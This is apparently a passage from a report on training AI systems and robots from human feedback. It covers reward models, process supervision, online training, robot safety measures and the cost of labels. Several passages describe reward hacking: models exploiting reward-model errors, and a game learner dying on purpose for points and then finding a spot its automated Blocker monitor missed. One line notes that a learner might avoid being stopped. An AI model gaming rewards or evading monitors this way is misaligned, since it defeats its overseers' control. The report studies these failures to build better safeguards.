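Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues describe as widely used for training reasoning models, does not use this network. It samples several answers to the same question and subtracts their average score from each answer's score. If four answers score 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.5. Every word of the best answer then gets an advantage of +0.7, including any words that made the answer worse.

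More labels don't help separate two features that nearly always occur together. If the better answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour length. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with in its apps. Meta filtered the pairs of answers by the difference in length and in number of emojis so that the reward model would rely less on such features.

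A narrower question also makes credit assignment easier. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), an AI judge compares answers on one criterion at a time. If factual accuracy has a fifth of the weight in an overall verdict and two answers are nearly equal, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the verdict contains only 1/25 as much statistical information about accuracy as a direct comparison of accuracy would.

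Christiano and colleagues faced a similar choice when deciding how long their robot clips should be. Longer clips made each comparison more helpful, but less helpful per frame. Very short clips wasted time because people needed a moment to understand what they were seeing. They aimed for the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

### Labels on single reasoning steps

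Annotators can do some of the credit assignment themselves by judging each step of a model's reasoning, which researchers call process supervision. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked the steps of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, about 11 per solution. Developers use such labels to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps.

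Because step labels take much human work, researchers have looked for ways to produce them automatically. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If 8 of 10 completions succeed from step 3 but only 2 of 10 from step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake.

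Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that this takes a lot of computing and that the score may not reflect whether the step is correct, for example when a model makes a mistake but recovers in most of its completions. They instead trained a judge to reason about a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer was right. The judge was rewarded only for the final prediction, but checking the steps accurately made that prediction easier. It had 4 billion parameters and trained on only 3,200 solutions, none with step labels, yet it performed strongly on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning.

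Work from 2026 suggests that step scores are most useful alongside a reliable check of the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that such a check is hard to game but does not show which steps helped. A process reward model provides that information, but it can be biased, and the language model can learn to exploit its errors. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that models rewarded only for final answers can rely on shortcuts such as memorised patterns, while step rewards can make training unstable and the reasoning needlessly long.

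VeriGate therefore uses the final check to control when the step scores count. Posterior GRPO, which trains models to write programs, likewise rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. The question about bread has no such automatic check, so a developer who used step scores there would have less protection against reasoning that only looks good.

### Labels that describe an older model

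Offline training uses a fixed set of labels on answers that an earlier model wrote. As training changes the model, its answers become less like the ones people judged. If the model begins to put every explanation in a table, but none of the labelled answers had one, the labels don't show whether people want tables.

Live approval doesn't have this problem, because the trainer judges what the robot is doing now. Labels on recordings can be almost as up to date if developers keep collecting them, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. They ran three processes at the same time:

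- The simulated robot or game player acted, and learned from the rewards that the reward model predicted.
- The software chose pairs of clips from this behaviour and sent them to a person.
- The software updated the reward model with the new comparisons.

For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained robot, and the software then asked for fewer as training went on. For Atari games, the software kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones had enough influence. It trained three reward models and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing at random. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

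Christiano and colleagues then tested collecting all the labels at the start. Software with access to the true reward made the comparisons, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. Learners with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers explain that the learner's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model fitted only to early behaviour captures just part of the true reward.

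Both versions learned from comparisons of recorded clips, so the advantage came from judging the learner's current behaviour, which did not require watching it live.

### Fresh answers without fresh labels

Most recent experiments with language models generate new answers during training but collect no new human labels. The current model writes the answers, and a reward model or an automatic checker determines which is better. Researchers call this online training, even though no person judges the answers live.

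*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same human comparisons and the same loss. The offline models learned from the answers in the dataset. The online models wrote new answers, and a preference model trained on the same dataset judged them. On all four datasets, the online models reached higher peak performance, and they generally did better at any given distance from the starting model. The offline models were better at recognising which of two answers was preferred but wrote worse answers. Using larger models didn't close the gap.

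Lanchantin and colleagues tested how recent the answers need to be by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varying how often they updated the copy that wrote the answers. An automatic checker judged the mathematics answers, and an existing reward model judged those to general requests. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 test and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge.

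| Training | Copy that writes the answers | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Updated every 10 training steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Updated every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Updating the copy every 100 steps also worked well in mathematics, with an accuracy of 58.9%, but it made training unstable for general requests.

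The mathematics checker adds new information by comparing each answer with the correct one. A reward model trained on the original labels adds no information about people's preferences beyond what the labels contain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers an explanation for why the reward model still helps. Judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a limited set of labels may be enough to learn a good reward model. Training then only has to search for language models that score well under it.

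An experiment in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) supports part of this explanation. Starting from the same labels, offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, compared with 72.7% for three rounds of DPO on fresh answers. Those rounds used a separate preference model, which predicted the correct choice better than the offline DPO model did. The researchers then used its predictions to soften the original labels, so that a choice might count as a 73% preference instead of a certain one. Offline training on the softened labels reached 68.0%, closing half the gap without fresh answers.

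Relying on a separate judge is a weakness when the judge is poor. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, training on fresh answers still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, at 54.4% compared with 49.1%. When they reversed 45%, the win rate fell to 37.6% for offline DPO and to 11.3% for training on fresh answers, which got worse with each round.

Training on fresh answers can also fail when nobody has deliberately corrupted the reward model. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a model's results on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly exploiting the reward model's biases. The best source of answers may also change during training, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that answers from other models sometimes work better than the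 model's own.

Developers should therefore test the judge on the current model's answers before training on them. If the judge does badly, they need new human labels before they generate more answers.

### What laboratories do now

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relies much less on human labels than the developers of InstructGPT did in 2022. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses simple rules and test cases to evaluate answers on tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has stopped using reward models that only output a score. Instead, the language model itself judges answers using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The company reports that this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

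Human choices can also help train such judges. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people compared research reports, and a model learned from their choices to write a separate rubric for each question. Judgements based on these rubrics matched people's preferences about 65% of the time.

Tasks with checkable answers and tasks that depend on taste each need their own training signal. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model only on general requests, its Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task raised it to 57.3%.

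Human preference pairs remain central to training Meta's chat characters, because a character's reply has no correct answer to check. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model trained on their choices provided the main training signal for 15 versions of the language model up to April 2025. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation. They found user behaviour noisy and ended up using these predictions only to select training examples.

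In late 2024, new batches of labels arrived about every four to six weeks. A reward model trained on labels up to September agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the October labels to the training data raised agreement on the October batch to 72.1%. The conversations may have changed between batches as well as the models' replies, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the new models alone.

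The conversations used for reinforcement learning also need to be recent. In a test with real users, Meta compared two models trained from the same starting point, one on conversations with its latest model and one on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on recent conversations increased engagement among active users by 10.6% and the breadth of engagement across users by 1.6% relative to the other. Meta still used offline DPO, but only as a small patch for urgent safety or style problems before reinforcement learning on newly written replies.

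Nie and colleagues also tested whether several people need to label each pair. They trained one reward model on a single label per pair and another only on pairs where three annotators agreed. Both were about 71% accurate on a test set of unanimous choices, compared with 67% for an untrained model. On a test set with one label per pair, the trained models scored 59–60% and the untrained one 59%, so training seemed to make almost no difference. Single labels can therefore be good enough for training a reward model on subjective preferences, but an auditor should test the model on pairs where several people agree.

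## Safety and physical limits while a robot learns

A language model can write thousands of answers in an afternoon, and annotators can read them a week later without the delay causing harm. A robot arm can make only one attempt at a time, and if it knocks a cup off a shelf, the cup may break before the trainer gives any feedback.

### What a body changes

A robot gathers experience in real time, one attempt at a time. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. Each task took 18,000 to 82,000 steps, or 29 to 131 minutes at about ten steps a second. Simulated learners can practise for thousands of hours because a simulator can run faster than real time and in many copies, while a single real arm would have to run day and night for six weeks to practise for a thousand hours.

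A person also has to reset the scene between attempts. In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots to pack a smartphone into a box, fold laundry, sort products and assemble a phone kit. They report that the trained robot packed 92.5 phones an hour, or one every 39 seconds, not counting the time a person spent putting everything back. If each reset took 20 seconds, the rate including resets would be about 61 an hour.

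Every attempt also wears down the hardware, as Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *BEE*. Safety also affects which methods researchers can compare. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) left one method out of most of its real-robot tests, partly because of the potential danger. It did include TAMER, which completed no task with feedback that was enough for the paper's own method.

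A developer also can't show a robot exactly the same situation twice. In the phone-packing task, the starting position varied by 3 cm in each direction. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the robot hung up a snack packet that changed shape in the gripper, so it had to move the packet to a slightly different place each time. One attempt may succeed and the next fail because of the starting position, so measuring success takes many attempts. Yang and colleagues tested each final policy 60 times per task, and even then the difference between their method's 87% on product sorting and a simpler method's 82% could have been due to chance.

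These limits come from the physical body. They would be the same if annotators compared recordings of the arm a week later.

### What the trainer cannot see

A trainer and a robot can also perceive different things. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The software chose between these actions using only the distance and angle from Nexi to an object on the floor. Knox was the trainer, and could move the object and press buttons for +1 and −1 on a presentation remote.

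Infrared cameras tracked the object. When the trainer moved it out of their range, the software kept using its last known position. If the trainer carried the object from in front of Nexi to a spot behind the robot, out of range, and pressed + when Nexi turned round, the software would learn that turning was correct when the object was in front. This loss of tracking was the most common cause of failed training sessions. Knox and colleagues fixed it with an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

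The trainer also couldn't see exactly when an action began, because Nexi took a moment to move visibly after switching actions. A button press could therefore apply to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, which gave the trainer enough time to see and judge it. When two actions had the same predicted approval, the software repeated the previous one to reduce how often this ambiguity arose.

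Nexi learned five behaviours, such as approaching the object, stopping at conversational distance from it, and turning away. The first took 27 minutes of active training. The other four, which the trainer taught after adding the alarm, took 5 to 10 minutes each. The trainer had more practice and a better strategy by then, so the alarm may explain only part of the improvement.

Knox and colleagues note that such mismatches generally don't occur in simulation. On a real robot, the developer can reduce them by showing the trainer what the software perceives. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment by Crick and colleagues in which some people controlled a robot using only what it could sense, while others had a video feed. The people with the limited view did the task worse, but the robot learned more from their demonstrations.

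### Why disapproval does not stop the arm

Suppose the arm's hand is moving towards a glass at 0.25 metres per second. A trainer who takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond will press − after the hand has travelled another 5 to 20 cm. The press only changes the numbers the software uses to choose later movements, so it doesn't stop the hand.

One press of − may not change the robot's next movement. Suppose TAMER predicts approval of 0.9 for moving forward and 0.3 for stopping, with a step size of 0.2. After one −, the prediction for moving forward falls to 0.9 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.9) = 0.52, which is still the highest, so the hand keeps moving. A second − lowers it to 0.22, below the prediction for stopping. COACH changes the probabilities of actions, so the robot can still happen to repeat an action the trainer just criticised.

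Learning rules are also designed to soften criticism. Nexi's software averaged the feedback from several similar situations so that one mistaken press wouldn't cause erratic behaviour. It also pulled its predictions towards zero so that a few early − presses wouldn't make Nexi stop trying an action. Both choices help a robot learn from an imperfect trainer, but they also weaken the effect of a genuine warning.

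A robot that learns from corrections has to start a wrong movement before the trainer can criticise it, though she may see a collision coming and press − during the approach. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general. Unless a learner has prior knowledge or a model of its surroundings, it learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying that action or a similar one.

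A learner may also need more than one mistake to learn what to avoid. Saunders and colleagues made the bottom of the screen off limits in the video game Pong. Each time the learner's paddle went there, it received a penalty larger than anything it could earn in a game. The learner mostly stayed away but never stopped going there completely.

A learner that had mastered the game still attempted the forbidden move because it forgot what it had learned about the bottom of the screen. It rarely went there, and training on other situations overwrote that knowledge. The probability that it would choose the forbidden move kept changing, from one in a billion to 0.3. In normal training, it attempted the move about once in 80 games. It made no attempts when the researchers switched off learning and made it always choose its most probable action. A robot that keeps learning therefore needs protection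 even after it appears to have learned what to avoid.

### Limits and a stop button

The simplest protection is a speed limit, which works even if nobody is paying attention. The table shows how far the robot's hand travels before the trainer responds and while it brakes, if it decelerates at 1 m/s².

| Speed | Travel before the response | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 m/s (Nexi's speed) | 1.5–6 cm | 0.3 cm | 2–6 cm |
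| 0.25 m/s | 5–20 cm | 3 cm | 8–23 cm |
| 1 m/s | 20–80 cm | 50 cm | 70–130 cm |

Doubling a robot's speed doubles the distance it travels before it starts to brake, but quadruples both its braking distance and the energy of an impact. The robot needs a limit on force as well as speed, because even a slow gripper can crush a cup or trap a finger. Both limits should be set in the software that drives the motors, where training can't change them.

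A developer can also restrict which movements the robot relearns. In two of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, training could adjust only the joints of the right arm. In the snack task, it could adjust the hand's position and angle but not the gripper.

Limits on the robot don't slow objects it drops. A cup that falls 50 cm hits the table in about 0.3 seconds, before many trainers can respond.

A stop button acts on the robot directly. Nexi's trainer had one on the same remote as the + and − buttons, and pressing it made the robot stand still and switched training off. The trainer's reaction time delayed a stop as much as a −, but the stop ended the movement. The developer has to decide in advance what the robot does when stopped, because an arm that goes limp will drop whatever it is holding. Switching training off also matters, because a robot that learns from being stopped may learn to avoid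 the stop instead of the danger.

### Approval before the movement

A trainer's reaction time no longer matters if the trainer judges a movement before the robot makes it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal proposed this in 2012 in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*. They planned to have the robot Nexi use its face and body to show what it was about to do, so that a trainer could reject a harmful action and the robot could learn to avoid it without trying it. The headset that shows an operator the next 1.5 seconds of an arm's planned motion serves a similar purpose.

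Newer robots make such previews easier. Many now use vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes these as models that start from web images and text and then learn to output robot actions. Those that handle objects usually plan a chunk of future actions at a time, and software could display the whole chunk.

The drawback of live approval is that it slows the robot down. Yang and colleagues' robots made 30 small movements a second. When packing phones, they carried out 25 movements, or 0.83 seconds of motion, before planning again. If a person needed 0.8 seconds to approve each plan, the task would take about twice as long. In the other three tasks, the robots planned again after only five movements, so the work would take almost six times as long. The 0.8 seconds is the average time people took to judge a frame of Pong, and approving a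 robot's plan would probably take longer.

A preview also shows only where the robot intends to move. It doesn't show that the cup is wet and will slip.

### A model that learns what to block

Saunders and colleagues tested approval before execution on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. The learner proposed an action at each step. If the overseer judged it catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even at the start of training, the software carried out a safe action instead and gave the learner a penalty. The overseer allowed actions that were merely poor.

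After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a second model, the Blocker, on the overseer's decisions so that it could make such decisions automatically. They set it to err toward blocking too much, as long as the learner could still learn the game. The Blocker then oversaw the learner for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

The overseer kept the paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong and stopped the learner from shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders. The learners still played well and caused no catastrophes, whereas a learner without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other learners, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area, so people don't need to repeat the work for every new learner.

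The results were worse in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level. A learner can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by going on to the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, a position that looked different from the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

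They estimated the human work with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. It was this short because an untrained learner often tried to enter the forbidden area. Once the learner had learned to avoid the area, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Collecting enough examples to train a Blocker therefore takes longer when the learner is already safer.

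Saunders and colleagues estimated that human oversight of a learner in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms, would take at least a year. The learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and at 0.8 seconds per frame this comes to two and a half years.

Researchers have suggested having learners seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation, or having them call a person only when they approach something dangerous or unfamiliar. With the second approach, the software that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger.

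All the evidence comes from games, which the researchers slowed down for the overseer, but a falling cup cannot be slowed down. They also chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. If a robot arm left a cup too near the edge of a shelf, the overseer would have to recognise the mistake when the arm let go.

### Taking over on real robots

In recent work on real robots, people more often take control when something goes wrong. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model on its own attempts, labels of success or failure, and corrections from experts who took over. On some of the hardest tasks, this training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the tasks completed per hour. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

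In Yang and colleagues' method, the robot first imitates 50 to 150 demonstrations, then attempts the task while an operator watches. If the robot is about to drop or damage the phone, the operator takes over with a virtual-reality headset and controllers, and the software marks the robot's part of the attempt as a failure. If the robot fails or runs out of time, the operator recreates the situation and shows the robot how to recover. After 50 successful attempts, or about 100 for phone assembly, the software retrains the policy and the cycle repeats.

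The robot loses one point per step and, if it fails, additional points equal to the average number of steps in an attempt. Dropping the phone early therefore loses more points than finishing a typical attempt, which discourages the robot from failing on purpose to escape the per-step penalty.

Zhao and colleagues observed that human corrections are more consistent in some respects than in others. When people corrected a robot arm plugging in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much for one joint as for another. The BEE software therefore keeps the robot close to the human correction where people are consistent and gives it more freedom where they are not.

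| Method | Task | Success before | Success after | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | Phone packing | 5% | 80% | – |
| ALOE | Laundry folding | 15% | 58.7% | – |
| ALOE | Product sorting | 5% | 87% | – |
| ALOE | Phone assembly | 10% | 95% | 81.2%, falling to 6.0% |
| BEE | Phone charging, final phase | 90% | 100% | 12.2% |
| BEE | Snack hanging | 0% | 85% | 17.0% |
| BEE | Cloth aligning, final phase | 36.7% | 90% | 65.3% |
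| UniIntervene++ | Average of five tasks | – | 89.7% | 0.77% |

The figures in different rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks and robots differ. These systems learn from whether the attempt succeeded and from what the person did after taking over. Unlike TAMER, none of them uses a person's approval of individual movements.

Lin and colleagues needed so little human control because software did most of the correcting. At intervals, a scheduler chose among the robot's current policy, a controller that steered the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that combined ready-made movements for the task. The scheduler also left the robot unassisted at times to test its performance. On average, the controller and the program together controlled 55% of the training steps. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

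Without help from people or software, the robot never succeeded at moving the ring or folding a towel. Its success rate on both tasks was also 0% when only the task program was removed. Some of the human effort had therefore moved from correcting the robot to preparing the program and the demonstrations.

An earlier version, *UniIntervene* (2026), reported 57% fewer human interventions and 8.6% higher success than HIL-SERL, a standard method in which an operator corrects the robot during reinforcement learning. When Lin and colleagues compared the two again, UniIntervene still had less human control (18.8%, compared with 54.0% for HIL-SERL), but the two had the same average success rate, 83.7%.

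Training the robot to move the ring took 131 minutes. People controlled it for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds, but someone had to be ready to take over for safety throughout. Anyone planning a similar project should therefore count the full two hours as supervision time.

Takeovers also won't prevent a sudden collision if people wait until the robot gets stuck before stepping in, as they tended to do in *Q-OIL*'s study, though waiting may be fine for teaching.

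Corrections can also conflict with what the robot is learning. A person may grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. Q-OIL therefore uses corrections to guide where the robot explores, instead of having it copy them exactly. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with none for a method that copied corrections more directly.

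Handing control from a robot to a person can be dangerous. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots, cites evidence that a robot's hand can jump if the operator's controls don't match the robot's pose when the person takes over. The two should match before control passes to the person.

### Text before and after release

An annotator can read a terrible answer without anyone following its advice. A language model can therefore write thousands of bad answers during training and use up only computing time and perhaps some labels. This is safe because the output is text and users don't see it, and it would be just as safe if the annotator rated answers instead of comparing them.

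The danger comes later, when people read answers that nobody has checked. Saunders and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down. They argue that people watching in real time could have prevented the tweets.

Labels also cover only the situations that annotators saw. If they judged answers about storing bread but none about storing insulin, the reward model will still score an answer about insulin, with no evidence that the score is right. The Road Runner Blocker failed in the same way when the learner moved to an unfamiliar part of the screen.

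Much of this protection disappears when a language model can use tools, for example to send emails, delete files or make payments. Its text then has effects before anyone judges it, as a robot's movements do. The safeguards used for robots also apply here, with restricted permissions in place of limits on speed and force. A developer can also train the model on a disposable copy of a file system and restore it after each attempt, which is much easier than resetting a kitchen for a robot. Restoring the copy doesn't undo effects outside it, such as a real email the model has sent.

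Approval before execution is also easier with software, because a program can usually wait while someone reads a command, whereas an arm can't pause in the middle of a throw. But checking commands still takes a lot of labour. If one command in 100,000 is harmful and a person needs ten seconds to check each command, then by Saunders and colleagues' formula, collecting 120 harmful examples to train an automatic Blocker would take almost four years of continuous reading.

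## What a label costs

Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour of overseeing a learner from the number of judgements and the seconds each one takes. A full budget also has to include pay, robot time, resets between attempts and repeat labels from other people. The total then has to be spread over the time the labels stay useful.

### Ten minutes with the arm

Suppose the trainer rates the robot arm by moving a pointer along a scale, and the software records the pointer's position twice a second. Ten minutes of this gives 1,200 labelled moments. Zhang and colleagues also used ten minutes of continuous feedback in their GUIDE experiments and paid each trainer $20 a session.

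The trainer and the arm are busy for longer than ten minutes. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, there are 20 attempts, and putting the cup back at 20 seconds a time adds nearly seven minutes. Preparing the arm and explaining the task might take another ten. With invented rates of $20 an hour for the trainer and $10 an hour for the arm, the session costs

(10 + 6.7 + 10) / 60 × ($20 + $10) = $13.35

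That is about 1.1 cents per reading, which makes the labels look cheaper than they are. Half a second after one reading, the arm has barely moved and the trainer probably still thinks the same of it. For estimating an average, a standard formula gives the number of independent readings that n correlated ones are worth:

independent readings ≈ n × (1 − c) / (1 + c)

Here c is the correlation between neighbouring readings. If c = 0.9, the 1,200 readings carry as much information as about 63 independent ones, each of which costs 21 cents. Reading the pointer ten times a second would produce 6,000 labels, but neighbouring labels would be more strongly correlated, so the formula would still give about 63.

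To get more information, the developer needs more time with the arm. Hiring a second trainer doesn't help much if there is only one arm. It is also hard to get a second opinion on the same movements, because the arm will behave differently if another trainer repeats the session. The second trainer could rate a recording of the first session, which takes no robot time, but her signals would no longer be live.

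How long a trainer's ratings stay useful depends on the learning rule. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to imitate each trainer's ratings, then used it in place of the trainer for another ten minutes of training. Ratings that compare an action with the robot's current behaviour, as assumed in COACH, go out of date as that behaviour changes.

### Three opinions on a pair

Most of the time spent on a pairwise label goes to reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers before choosing the better answer. Each choice took an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes).

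Annotators in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, earned £9 an hour, about $12. At that rate, a choice that takes seven minutes costs $1.40. Three opinions on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $4,200 and take 349 hours of work, which many annotators could share and finish within days.

Some labels will be unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, at a cost of $40.98 per 100 labels. Dropping unreliable workers, who still had to be paid, raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. The same rate of loss would raise the price of the 1,000 pairs to about $9,500.

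Actual spending can be close to this estimate. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests AI judges on very long videos, reports 87 hours of human annotation at an average of $8.23 an hour. Three people judged each of 152 pairs, so each pair cost about $4.70 if all the hours went on those pairs. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid only one cent per comparison, which covers three seconds of reading at £9 an hour.

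| Judge | Per judgement | Judgements per pair | Per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers at one cent each | $0.01 | 3 | $30 |
| People reading long answers at £9 an hour | $1.40 | 3 | $4,200 |
| The same people, with 56% of labels discarded | $3.18 | 3 | $9,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.001 | 1 | $1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $0.015 | 1 | $15 |

These differences matter because serious datasets are large. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five people. At seven minutes a judgement and £9 an hour, the wages would come to between $170,000 and $283,000. The real rates aren't public, and specialists probably cost more. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data company at about $500,000.

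Such a contract might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Lambert expects developers to throw out more of the early batches, while they and the company are still working out what they want. If the first two of six equal batches are unusable, the price per usable label rises by half. The usable labels can also go out of date quickly. Meta's reward model for chat characters was much less accurate on the next month's labels, so a developer in Meta's position should budget for new labels every month or two.

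### How much people agree

Repeat labels are worth buying only if people disagree. CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Their annotators' κ was 0.47. If each answer in a pair wins equally often, two annotators agree on about 73.5% of pairs.

If one answer in each pair is better and annotators make mistakes independently, agreement of 73.5% implies that each person is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 93% of the time, but would cost three times as much. If people disagree because they want different things, there may be no right answer, and extra votes show which preference is more common.

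Published agreement figures often depend on what the researchers discarded. Wang and colleagues report a κ of 0.89 after keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair and removing pairs on which those three still differed widely. Their κ also gives less weight to small disagreements than to large ones. *TaP* (2025) reports raw agreement of nearly 80% between people, compared with 60–75% in other work.

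### The price of an AI judge

An AI model can choose between two answers for a tiny fraction of a human labeler's wage. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five models' choices with human labels on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human label 71.0% of the time at about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 matched it 69.5% of the time at about $0.015. Both models judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the software recorded a tie if the verdicts differed.

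These models are no longer the newest, but most of them favoured formatted text more than people did, and a lower price doesn't solve that problem. Soumik also gave the judges 30 pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73–97% of the time. A reward model trained on the models' choices would learn to favour that formatting.

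Asking more AI judges may not help, because they tend to share their mistakes. In *TaP*, AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which is more often than people did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that small specialised judges, which cost about one cent per 1,000 items, made mistakes in the same places as general models costing $0.37 to $4.11. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Averaging labels from several AI judges reduces noise but doesn't remove the bias they share.

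This may be why the leading laboratories still buy human labels. Lambert notes that they treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels work about as well. A cheap compromise is to have people label a random sample of the pairs the AI judged, and to check whether their disagreements with the AI follow a pattern.

### Bits per label

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. One choice between two responses carries at most one bit, however long the responses are, and forty presses of + or − carry at most forty bits. Ratings on a finer scale can carry more, up to three bits for eight levels, but Lambert points out that developers have often reduced such ratings to a choice between two options before training the reward model.

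Mistakes lower these limits. If a person is right with probability q and both answers are equally likely to be better, one label carries

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits

For the annotators who were right 84% of the time, this is 0.37 bits.

| Labels | Limit without noise or repetition | With the stated noise or repetition |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, right 84% of the time | 1 bit | 0.37 |
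| Three such choices on three different pairs | 3 bits | 1.12 |
| Three such choices on the same pair | 1 bit | 0.72 |
| Forty separate presses, each right 90% of the time | 40 bits | 21 |
| Forty presses, each with a 95% chance of repeating the last | 40 bits | At most 12 |

The second and third rows cost the same, so a developer training a reward model usually learns more from labels on new pairs than from repeat labels on the same pairs. This fits Meta's experience that single labels were good enough for training. An auditor who needs to know which answer is better in a particular pair has more reason to pay for repeat labels.

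The bits in the table are about different things, so they don't show that live approval is the richer signal. Forty presses about grip and speed may not show whether the cup will reach the shelf. One choice between two answers covers their facts, tone and length, but doesn't show which of these decided it. The information a label adds also depends on how well the software can already predict it. If the software gives a 99% probability that the trainer will press + for a lift, another + adds about 0.014 bits.

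Results from CH-Wang and colleagues show why counting labels misleads. Their annotators also marked the passages they disliked, and a language model rewrote those passages one at a time. Each rewrite gave a new training pair, made up of the answer before and after the change. The marking raised annotation time by only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds, but multiplied the number of pairs by about ten. The researchers themselves warn against simply counting pairs.

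| Training pairs | Number | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary answers | 277 | 1,465 |
| Before and after one rewrite, sampled | 277 | 1,620 |
| Before and after one rewrite, all | 1,303 | 1,634 |

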